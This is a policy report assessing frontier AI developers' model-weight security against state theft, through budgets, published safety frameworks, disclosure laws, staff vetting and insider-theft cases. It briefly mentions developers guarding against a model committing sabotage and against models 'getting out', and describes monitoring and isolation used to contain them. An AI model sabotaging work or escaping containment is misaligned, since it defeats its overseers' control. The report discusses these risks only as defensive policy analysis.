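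Defence contractors are in some ways the closest comparison, since foreign spies also want their secrets, but there doesn't seem to be an equally good survey of their security spending. The Pentagon requires contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, and has begun to make many of them pass outside assessments. It doesn't require them to spend a set percentage on security, so a contractor that meets the requirements cheaply can keep the savings. The Pentagon has long bought from companies that spies target, and its decision to check controls rather than spending suggests that controls are the better measure.

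### What a security budget would leave out

Even an official figure would need careful reading, because companies use the word "security" for very different work. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in January 2024 that Meta had about 40,000 people working on "safety and security" and had invested more than $20 billion in it since 2016. Much of that effort went into finding harmful posts and fake accounts. Little of it can have gone into protecting AI model weights, because Meta was then releasing weights publicly.

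Spending to protect customers' data is hard to separate from spending to protect the weights. A developer with millions of users has to guard their conversations and payment details, and a breach would bring lawsuits. Some of that work, such as secure logins and network monitoring, also protects the weights. Much of it doesn't, and a thief could copy the weights without touching a customer's account. An evaluator should ask the developer to report the two kinds of spending separately and explain how it divided shared costs.

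A developer that rents computing power spends more on protection than its security budget shows. The cloud provider pays for the fences, the guards and much of the secure hardware, and recovers the cost through the rent. If 1% of Anthropic's compute commitments went towards security, that would be about $9 billion over the life of the contracts. A developer that builds its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, would have to record these costs itself, so it might appear to spend more on security without being better protected.

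Renting compute also adds people who might be able to steal a developer's model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, argues that Anthropic's weights can be no more secure than its compute providers make them. Anthropic committed to resisting corporate espionage teams, and the post counts those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon among them. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $121.3 billion, and Huxiu reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029. Google and SpaceX both own direct competitors. Anthropic had noticed the problem, since its 2025 policy required it to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. Hiring more staff at Anthropic would only partly address weaknesses at a provider's facilities.

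Spending is also an input, so a company can spend heavily and still be poorly protected, for example if it buys ten overlapping security products but leaves one storage folder open. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Just Leaked Upcoming Model With “Unprecedented Cybersecurity Risks”* that a lapse in the system behind Anthropic's public website revealed an unreleased model. The right setting would presumably have cost almost nothing. Budgets also often rise after a break-in, so the company with the fastest-growing security budget may be one that was recently breached.

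Some of the best security controls hardly appear in a budget because their main expense is employees' lost time. Suppose that 2,000 researchers, costing $1 million a year each, lose 15 minutes of every eight-hour day because they can't copy weights to their own machines and must wait for a colleague's approval. The company loses about $62 million of their time a year. Its accounts record that money as research, and a rival that let everyone copy the weights freely would have the same security budget. To find the difference, an evaluator has to ask how many people can copy the weights and what restrictions they face.

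## Reading the developers' published security commitments

Budgets and job advertisements are only indirect evidence of whom a developer is trying to keep out. Its safety framework should be more direct evidence, because this published policy sets out the safeguards, including security, that the developer will apply as its models grow more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model-testing organisation METR, covers the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

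In each framework, an evaluator should look for the attackers that security must stop, the attackers it excludes, the event that triggers stronger protection, who checks compliance, and when the developer may drop the commitment. The exclusions and exit conditions are often in footnotes and appendices. A 2024 grading rubric from GovAI, an AI policy research centre, separates three questions that readers tend to confuse: whether a framework would keep the danger acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders could tell.

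A company may exceed or fall short of the minimum security its framework promises, though falling short has carried some legal risk in California since January 2026.

### The attackers Anthropic planned for

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Until 2026 the policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't correspond to those of RAND's security levels (SLs), so ASL-3 is not the same as SL3.

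The May 2025 version of the ASL-3 Security Standard covers activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that attack widely without picking a target. It leaves out states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing. Anthropic explained that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

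That explanation makes sense given what triggers the standard. One trigger is a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from such a model. The other is a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company worried mainly that such a model might itself commit sabotage.

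Neither trigger concerns a rival catching up. A Chinese company could gain a lot from stealing a model that was of no use to China's weapons scientists. Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent catastrophes, whereas the fear it expresses to Congress is largely about losing a lead, so the exclusion of states isn't hypocrisy by itself. But an evaluator should then ask where Anthropic has promised to protect its lead, and the 2025 policy contains no such promise for the models of that time.

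An older change shows the same pattern. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its lower standard, ASL-2, reasoning that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. By May 2026 it was calling distillation "systematic industrial espionage". The two positions are compatible if the first was about the risk of catastrophe and the second about competition from rivals.

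Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model needed the standard, though it had not established that it did. The company announced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person authorise access to the model weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them.

The second-person rule costs little, so its absence would count heavily against a developer. RAND lists hardware versions of the limit on outgoing data among its SL4 measures, so Anthropic had started on a defence that its own standard didn't require. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, still on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, also include fake copies of the weights to lure intruders, sweeps of offices for surveillance devices, and clearance levels that restrict access to training techniques. The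 clearance levels matter because the frameworks otherwise concentrate on weights and barely mention algorithmic secrets.

### Which insiders count

Eight days before activating its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats the standard covers. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. A footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

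The definition depends on access rather than skill, so even a careless engineer with the right permissions counts as a sophisticated insider. The standard therefore still covers "basic" insiders but excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 explicitly includes an insider with good access. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected at the time that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how many employees the exclusion covered, and that it might be a large share of them.

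Anthropic described the change as minor. According to the changelog, now part of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger from weapons of mass destruction comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. Anthropic reasons that a jailbreak is more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the few employees capable of theft don't change the risk much.

This argument is reasonable when applied to terrorists, but it fails for a rival state, which needs only one copy and one employee. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees applies to the people the footnote excludes.

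The timing looks bad too, since a company that lowers a standard just before declaring that it has met it invites suspicion. But a company preparing to apply a standard for the first time might also discover that the wording required something it had never intended. The change doesn't show that Anthropic stopped defending against foreign spies on its staff, and the second-person rule is partly a defence against them, but Anthropic did leave that threat out of what it promised to defend against.

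### From a requirement to a recommendation

The 2025 policy did promise protection against state-level thieves for later models. Once a model could dramatically speed up AI development, Anthropic would need at least an ASL-4 standard, which would provide that protection, and it expected that it might need something stronger. The policy also said that if ASL-3 security lagged, Anthropic would pause training of any model as capable as the one that needed the protection, and would delete the weights if interim measures failed. It added that such drastic steps should rarely be necessary.

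Anthropic rewrote its commitments in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what the whole industry ought to do, in two columns. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is in the industry column. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in that column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Narrower promises that depend on competitors have replaced the general promise to hold back a model until its protections were adequate.

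For models that automate research, the company column lists research projects on extreme security and a system of central records that AI would search for signs of theft or sabotage. These are useful activities, but Anthropic could complete all of them and still be unable to stop an attack by a state.

Even the recommendation is lower than it first appears. Anthropic says developers should be able to make a strong case that theft won't help anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, cause a catastrophe. It also says the level of security should depend on the strongest plausible thief outside a credible safety regime. China's government is outside any such regime today, and Anthropic's own paper on China implies a threat that calls for SL5 rather than SL4.

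The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps the two columns and adjusts the trigger. Anthropic will now judge that AI has automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the overall pace of progress and seems likely to increase it further. The second condition isn't met if the overall pace is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI.

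Anthropic designed the second condition to detect runaway progress, and it is a poor measure of a model's value to a thief. Suppose a chip shortage halves the pace of progress while a new model doubles it. The overall pace stays the same, so the condition isn't met. But a rival who stole the model would still have something that doubles the speed of research, and might have plenty of chips.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of its own risks is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must also approve it. Full outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has passed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out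 important information, though the trust can ask for one at any time. Reviewers must be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from testing whether a data centre can be broken into. A yearly outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether its defences work.

One small change in version 3.4 suggests concern about leaks. Anthropic used to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now guarantees the complete reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a lightly edited version, because some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

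### Progress on Anthropic's security goals

Anthropic now publishes its goals with target dates in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It calls them public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. An archive page, *Previous goals*, preserves the original wording, so readers can see when a target has changed.

| Security goal | Deadline | Progress reported by 19 October 2026 |
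|---|---|---|
| Start research projects on extreme security | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Simulate research under extreme security and list the parts needed | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical controls |
| Prototype a check that outputs come from the right weights | 30 September 2026 | Done, and running on real traffic |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
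| Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with data-centre and platform security added |

The second row is the most relevant to the fear of China. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed this work to put more people on the ordinary improvements in the last row. It wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built prototypes, measured how much they slowed people down, and started putting some of the necessary controls into production. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

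That is real movement in five months, in the direction we would expect if the fear were sincere. It also produces evidence that nobody else seems to have on how much extreme security reduces productivity. Anthropic has not published the figures. If it did, outsiders could check the most common excuse for weak security.

The project is weakest on physical security, which Anthropic set aside "in favor of other work". Secure buildings are among the slowest parts of SL5 to complete, so postponing them causes a longer delay than postponing software would. In October Anthropic added data-centre physical security to its goals, saying it matters more as the company builds its own sites. Its building plans over the next year will show whether this goal includes shielding.

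The deadline for Anthropic's broadest security goal, July 2027, may also come too late. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but doesn't list this one among them. Reaching full automation without state-level protection would have breached the 2025 policy, whereas under the current policy Anthropic would disclose it in a risk report.

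Anthropic redacts parts of the Roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and shows the full version to full-time staff, the board and the trust. The public will therefore be unable to check much of the grading, though moving a deadline and recording why at least makes the grading look honest.

### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, requires security practices for models with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice create a known biological threat. These practices include layered defences, access only for those whose jobs need it, multifactor login, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits.

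These measures are sensible, and most would also suit a bank, but the list doesn't specify which attackers they should stop. OpenAI refers to external and internal adversaries without saying whether they include amateur hackers or a state intelligence service such as China's Ministry of State Security, so nobody can say what would count as failing to meet the standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which AI Lab Watch published when the framework came out, made the same complaint and also pointed out that OpenAI had not specified its response to the next level up, "Critical".

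OpenAI acknowledged the gap and expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. In August 2026 it found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for hacking, and announced that it would revise the framework. On 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. No revised framework seems to have appeared in between, so OpenAI apparently had to work out the safeguards for its most dangerous model while building it.

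OpenAI's actions that summer are better evidence than the framework. It acted partly because of the Astra finding and partly because of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It isolated risky work from the internet, withdrew standing privileges and moved work involving Astra to stricter environments, with "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

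OpenAI did most of this to stop its models from getting out. Some of the measures, such as isolated networks and fewer privileges, would also hinder a thief trying to get in. The episode weakens the claim that competition leaves a leading developer no room to slow down for security, because OpenAI did slow down when the danger was its own model and the evidence was fresh. An evaluator can fairly ask why the danger of Chinese theft, which Altman described vividly in 2024, hadn't already prompted something similar.

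OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes decisions under the framework. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google ties its framework to RAND's scale, which makes it easier to read than OpenAI's. Google published *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the update, reports that Google raised its standard for models that could help people cause serious harm from SL2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google also added earlier triggers, so that assessment and protection begin before a model becomes critically dangerous.

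The label "2+" is awkward because a level that stops insiders and well-resourced criminals sounds much like SL3. By not calling it SL3, Google avoids claiming to meet all of RAND's measures for that level. In its 2025 versions, Google recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that fully automate it.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, is the least demanding on security. If a model reached Meta's highest risk category, Meta would stop developing it, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect it from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta could use "commercially practicable" to justify almost any level of security. At the time, Meta published the weights of its main models, so it had little to protect. It has since begun to keep its best models closed and now faces the same theft problem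 as other developers.

In August 2025 xAI wrote that its security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It gave no supporting evidence, and AI Lab Watch found the claim implausible. But xAI did specify a type of attacker, so a single well-documented theft by criminals would refute the claim.

| Framework | Thieves that present security should stop | Protection against a state that targets the developer |
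|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, corporate spies, insiders without access to weights | Required once models dramatically speed up AI research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | As above | Recommended to the whole industry |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not named | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | SL4 recommended for fully automated AI research (2025 versions) |
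| Meta, February 2025 | Not named | Not specified |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | Not specified |

No developer in the table promises that it can currently keep out a foreign state that specifically targets it. Any developer that tells governments such a state is racing against it therefore promises less security than that threat calls for, whatever its actual defences.

### When a competitor's conduct releases a developer

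Several frameworks allow a developer to do less than it committed to if other developers don't take similar precautions. If another company develops or releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but only if it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the other company.

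Google wrote in February 2025 that adopting its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". According to a third-party summary by ConductAtlas, Google still treats security in its current framework as fully beneficial only if the industry adopts it broadly. Meta places a model in its highest risk category only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model does not qualify if a competitor's model already enables the same catastrophe.

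Anthropic instead lists the circumstances in which it will hold back. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the danger is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the danger, it will match them, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

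The two promises to delay apply only when one developer is far ahead or when every developer is careful. Neither applies at present, because several companies are close together and at least some are careless. One reckless developer anywhere, including in China, is enough to cancel the second promise. The third promise works poorly for security, because companies hide their defences and Anthropic may never learn that a competitor has something worth copying. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it alone decides when.

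A sympathetic reader can point out that the commons problem is real, and that Anthropic's policy now lists the security the company thinks the industry needs alongside the security it is prepared to promise. This is very close to what AI Lab Watch had asked companies to do. An insincere company would have little reason to publish a standard it expects to miss. Supporters of the rewrite also argue that some of the old requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work by directing effort towards satisfying the policy's wording.

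Mowshowitz takes the opposite view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the new version leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. The timing gives this some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed the first automated-research threshold, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. However, that threshold required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already claimed to have, so the rewrite didn't spare it an immediate breach. It did remove the much harder requirement that came next.

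The argument from competition is also weaker for theft than for misuse. If criminals can get help with a bioweapon from a competitor's chatbot, a developer achieves less by blocking that help in its own. The same reasoning applies to stolen weights only if the thief could have got an equally good model elsewhere, which isn't the case if the thief stole the best one. It hardly applies to unpublished methods, because each developer has its own.

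The clauses alone don't show which reading is right, since a worried company and a cynical one would both want the flexibility. How a company uses its clause will be better evidence. OpenAI's clause requires a public admission, so a sudden drop in its safeguards without one would be damning. A company that blames its competitors should also be asking for a rule that binds them. Anthropic supported California's disclosure law in 2025 and has said that outside bodies should judge developers' safety arguments, but neither of the two policy goals it added in October 2026 is a security standard for model weights.

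### Outside estimates of actual security

No outsider has published a systematic assessment of any developer's actual security level. The closest thing to an overall figure is Thiergart's guess, made in a talk, that most developers are somewhere between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart works with leading developers, so the guess is informed, but it came without data or company names. If the guess is right, developers' practice roughly matches their promises, and both fall far short of what a race with China requires.

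An April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, was more alarming. Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who wrote it, interviewed people inside the leading developers and toured a large data centre with former special forces personnel. They described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for more than six months. Former OpenAI researchers also told them that staff had reported a security weakness on the company's internal chat and that it went unfixed for months. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared to be outdated.

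The first finding concerns sabotage, which would hurt an American developer in a race without giving China its model. The second is more relevant to the test because it suggests that people at the company knew of a problem and didn't fix it. But the sources are anonymous, and the published version omits the technical details. The finding is only moderate evidence about OpenAI's motives because outsiders can't tell whether the fix was cheap or whether senior executives had heard about the problem.

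Published scorecards cover more companies but contain less information about theft. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company more than a C+. Anthropic and OpenAI came top, Google DeepMind was slightly behind, and Meta and xAI received Ds. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' risk management in 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%. Neither organisation's score can substitute for a security level, because both rely mostly on what companies publish. A developer can raise its score by writing a better framework, and one with excellent secret defences gets little credit for them.

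### What the law makes developers disclose

Three sets of rules now require large developers to say something about protecting weights. None of them requires a particular RAND level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, comes closest to the evaluator's first question. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including outside non-state attackers and insiders. A March 2025 draft set SL3 as the minimum, but the final code lets each company choose its level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

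California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders. They must follow the framework and explain any important change to it. They also may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so embarrassment probably deters violations more than the fine does. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027 and so has not yet produced any information.

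OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to satisfy both California and the EU, is the clearest product of these laws so far. It groups its security measures under four headings taken almost word for word from the European code. OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, logs that access, screens its staff, and restricts outgoing data by default where models run. The approval rule is useful to know about because it is one of the cheap controls and a false statement about it could now break the law.

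But OpenAI's document doesn't name the attackers. It is only the public summary of a fuller European framework, so regulators in Brussels may know whom OpenAI is trying to stop. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so an evaluator who wants to know which promises California can enforce should read those as well as the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

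The duty to report incidents has a larger gap. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the best American model and used it to speed up its own research, nobody would be injured, at least at first, so the theft alone would not trigger that part of the law.

Securities law may fill the gap for some developers. Companies listed in the United States must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. This rule covers Alphabet and Meta, and has covered Anthropic since it went public in November 2026, but it does not cover OpenAI while it remains private. The company itself decides whether an incident is material. The Attorney General can also delay disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security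 or public safety, and news of a successful theft by a foreign state might well do so.

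## Checking staff vetting and controls on insiders

The published frameworks promise little protection against the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, for example, does not cover theft by anyone with access to the systems that process its weights. To judge how seriously a developer takes this risk, an evaluator has to look at how it hires people and what it lets them do.

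Insider controls suit the test because several are cheap and already routine in other industries. American securities firms must fingerprint most of their employees. Banks commonly require a second person to approve large transfers, and defence contractors that hold classified information must run a programme to detect insider threats.

### Six controls and what they cost

| Control | What it should catch | Main cost | What it misses |
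|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and background checks | False names, invented careers, relevant convictions | Perhaps a few hundred dollars per hire, plus a meeting in person | Spies with clean records |
| Continuing review | New debts, undisclosed second jobs, contacts with foreign officials | Staff time and some privacy | Whatever employees hide well |
| Access by need | Curious or dishonest staff outside a project | Slower research, because ideas mix less | Staff inside the project |
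| Approval by two people | One insider copying the weights | Minutes per request | Two insiders working together |
| Monitoring | Large or unusual copying | Software, analysts and some trust | Slow copying, photographs, memory |
| Separated offices | Eavesdropping and planted devices | Building work and less casual contact | People with permission to enter |

AI developers can usually afford to vet their staff thoroughly. The US government charges its agencies a little over $5,000 for the investigation behind a top-secret clearance. Companies can't buy that investigation, but if a private equivalent cost $5,500, checking 5,000 employees would cost $27.5 million. Anthropic takes in that much in about three and a half hours at its third-quarter rate.

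Vetting is a weak defence by itself, however, because spies are rare. Suppose that five of those 5,000 employees are spies, and that the checks flag 80% of spies and 2% of everyone else. They would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people, and miss the fifth. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, about 96% of those dismissed would be innocent. It would do better to use the results to decide whom to investigate further before granting sensitive access.

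Two-person approval does much more for its price, but its effect depends on who chooses the approver. Nevo's 50 employees each had a 2% chance of leaking the weights, which made a leak about 64% likely. Suppose that a colleague must approve every copy and that honest colleagues always refuse an improper request. If software picks the approver at random and each dishonest employee tries once, the chance of a leak falls to about 2%. If employees choose their own approvers, two dishonest ones could find each other, and the chance that the group contains at least two is about 26%. Random selection costs almost nothing, so an evaluator should ask how approvers are chosen.

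Continuing review has to include senior executives. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) recounts how Jensen Huang lost his post as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026 over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspect of passing information to Beijing. Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month and doesn't think the affair compromised company secrets. China denies any espionage. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, recommends teaching executives to recognise manipulation and giving colleagues a way to step in when the boss won't listen. These measures cost very little, but a founder may find them harder to accept than more expensive controls.

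### What developers have done, and when

The fullest account of developers' recent measures is a Financial Times investigation by Patrick McGee and Rafe Rosner-Uddin (24 November 2026), summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has hired from the CIA, closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need advance approval.

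The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, and on what the companies told it. Nobody outside the companies has tested whether the turnstiles or the monitoring work.

The timing of a measure is useful evidence. A developer that pays for a control before anything has gone wrong shows more concern than one that buys it after an embarrassing arrest, because even a company with no fear of foreign spies would then want to be seen to respond.

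| Date | Developer | Measure | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Paul Nakasone, former head of the National Security Agency, joins the board | US prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with theft in March |
| First half of 2025 | OpenAI | Fingerprint checks and tighter limits on who may discuss a project | DeepSeek had released its model in January |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Second person must authorise access to weights | No publicly known insider theft at Anthropic |
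| August 2025 | OpenAI | Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, becomes head of corporate security | The recorder case was still 13 months away |
| 2025 | Anthropic | National security advisory council, including a former CIA deputy director | No publicly known insider theft at Anthropic |
| Reported November 2026 | OpenAI | CIA hires, turnstiles, separate meeting areas | Unclear, because the start dates are not public |
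| Reported November 2026 | Anthropic | "Internal risk" recruits | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Reported November 2026 | Meta | Restricted building | Unclear, though Meta formed the lab only in mid-2025 |

An earlier Financial Times report, from July 2025, described the measures of early that year. In 2024, OpenAI staff working on the o1 model already had to check that a colleague was in the project's "tent", the group allowed to discuss it, before talking about it. OpenAI tightened these rules after accusing DeepSeek of distillation. Tents do not prevent distillation, so the company was also guarding against other threats, which is some evidence of a wider fear.

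But measures like these would make sense even for a company that wasn't worried about China. Tents and closed buildings also keep product plans from journalists and competitors. Meta had particular reason to want a closed building, because it had recruited many of its researchers from rivals at great expense.

Hiring figures are harder to explain that way. According to Ma, the workforce tracker Revelio Labs found that Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. OpenAI discovered the recorder at the end of September, and hiring a former intelligence officer usually takes months, so most of the increase probably began before then. The numbers are approximate, since former spies may not fully describe their careers on the public profiles the tracker uses.

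Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Even at the top of that range, Anthropic's 33 recruits would cost $16.5 million a year, or about 0.02% of its revenue. Like other cheap controls, they are only mildly reassuring.

Former intelligence officers can also help to win business. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the hiring rush with contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which it describes as convenient lifelines while AI companies' valuations are under threat. Winning contracts is a plausible reason to have a former senator on an advisory council, but not to employ someone to watch Anthropic's own employees, so an evaluator should count the two kinds of appointment separately.

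### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented insider theft at a developer is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. The thefts began in 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

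The files included chip designs and described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Prosecutors did not accuse Ding of taking any model weights. They said he had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), his lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

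In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the sentence also included two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine of $2,500, though Business Today (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government also imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan,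 and four entities connected with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus.

According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as though he was at work. Google began to question him in December 2023 after noticing some of his more recent uploads, and found the ones from 2022 only afterwards.

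Ding's theft went unnoticed for about 19 months, even though the judge considered it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A trained spy would presumably have done better. The case is strong evidence that Google's controls were weak in 2022 and 2023, but poor evidence that Google was insincere, because it had publicly expressed little fear of China at the time. It is more useful for judging what developers have done since the indictment, which showed them all how Ding did it. A developer that warns about China but still can't detect staff sending company documents to personal accounts has little excuse.

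### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

OpenAI's case is much more dramatic, but far less of it has been proven so far. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on about 30 September 2026 in a San Francisco room where executives often discussed unreleased research and strategy. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier.

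On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty, and 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) reports that his trial is due to start in January 2027.

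Everything that connects him to the device is therefore still an allegation. Prosecutors say that security cameras showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports the complaint's claims that he used a workplace tool to ask where the company's leaders sat, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. Prosecutors say he went back on 5 October and looked behind the television. Security staff found a second recorder in his unattended bag the same day.

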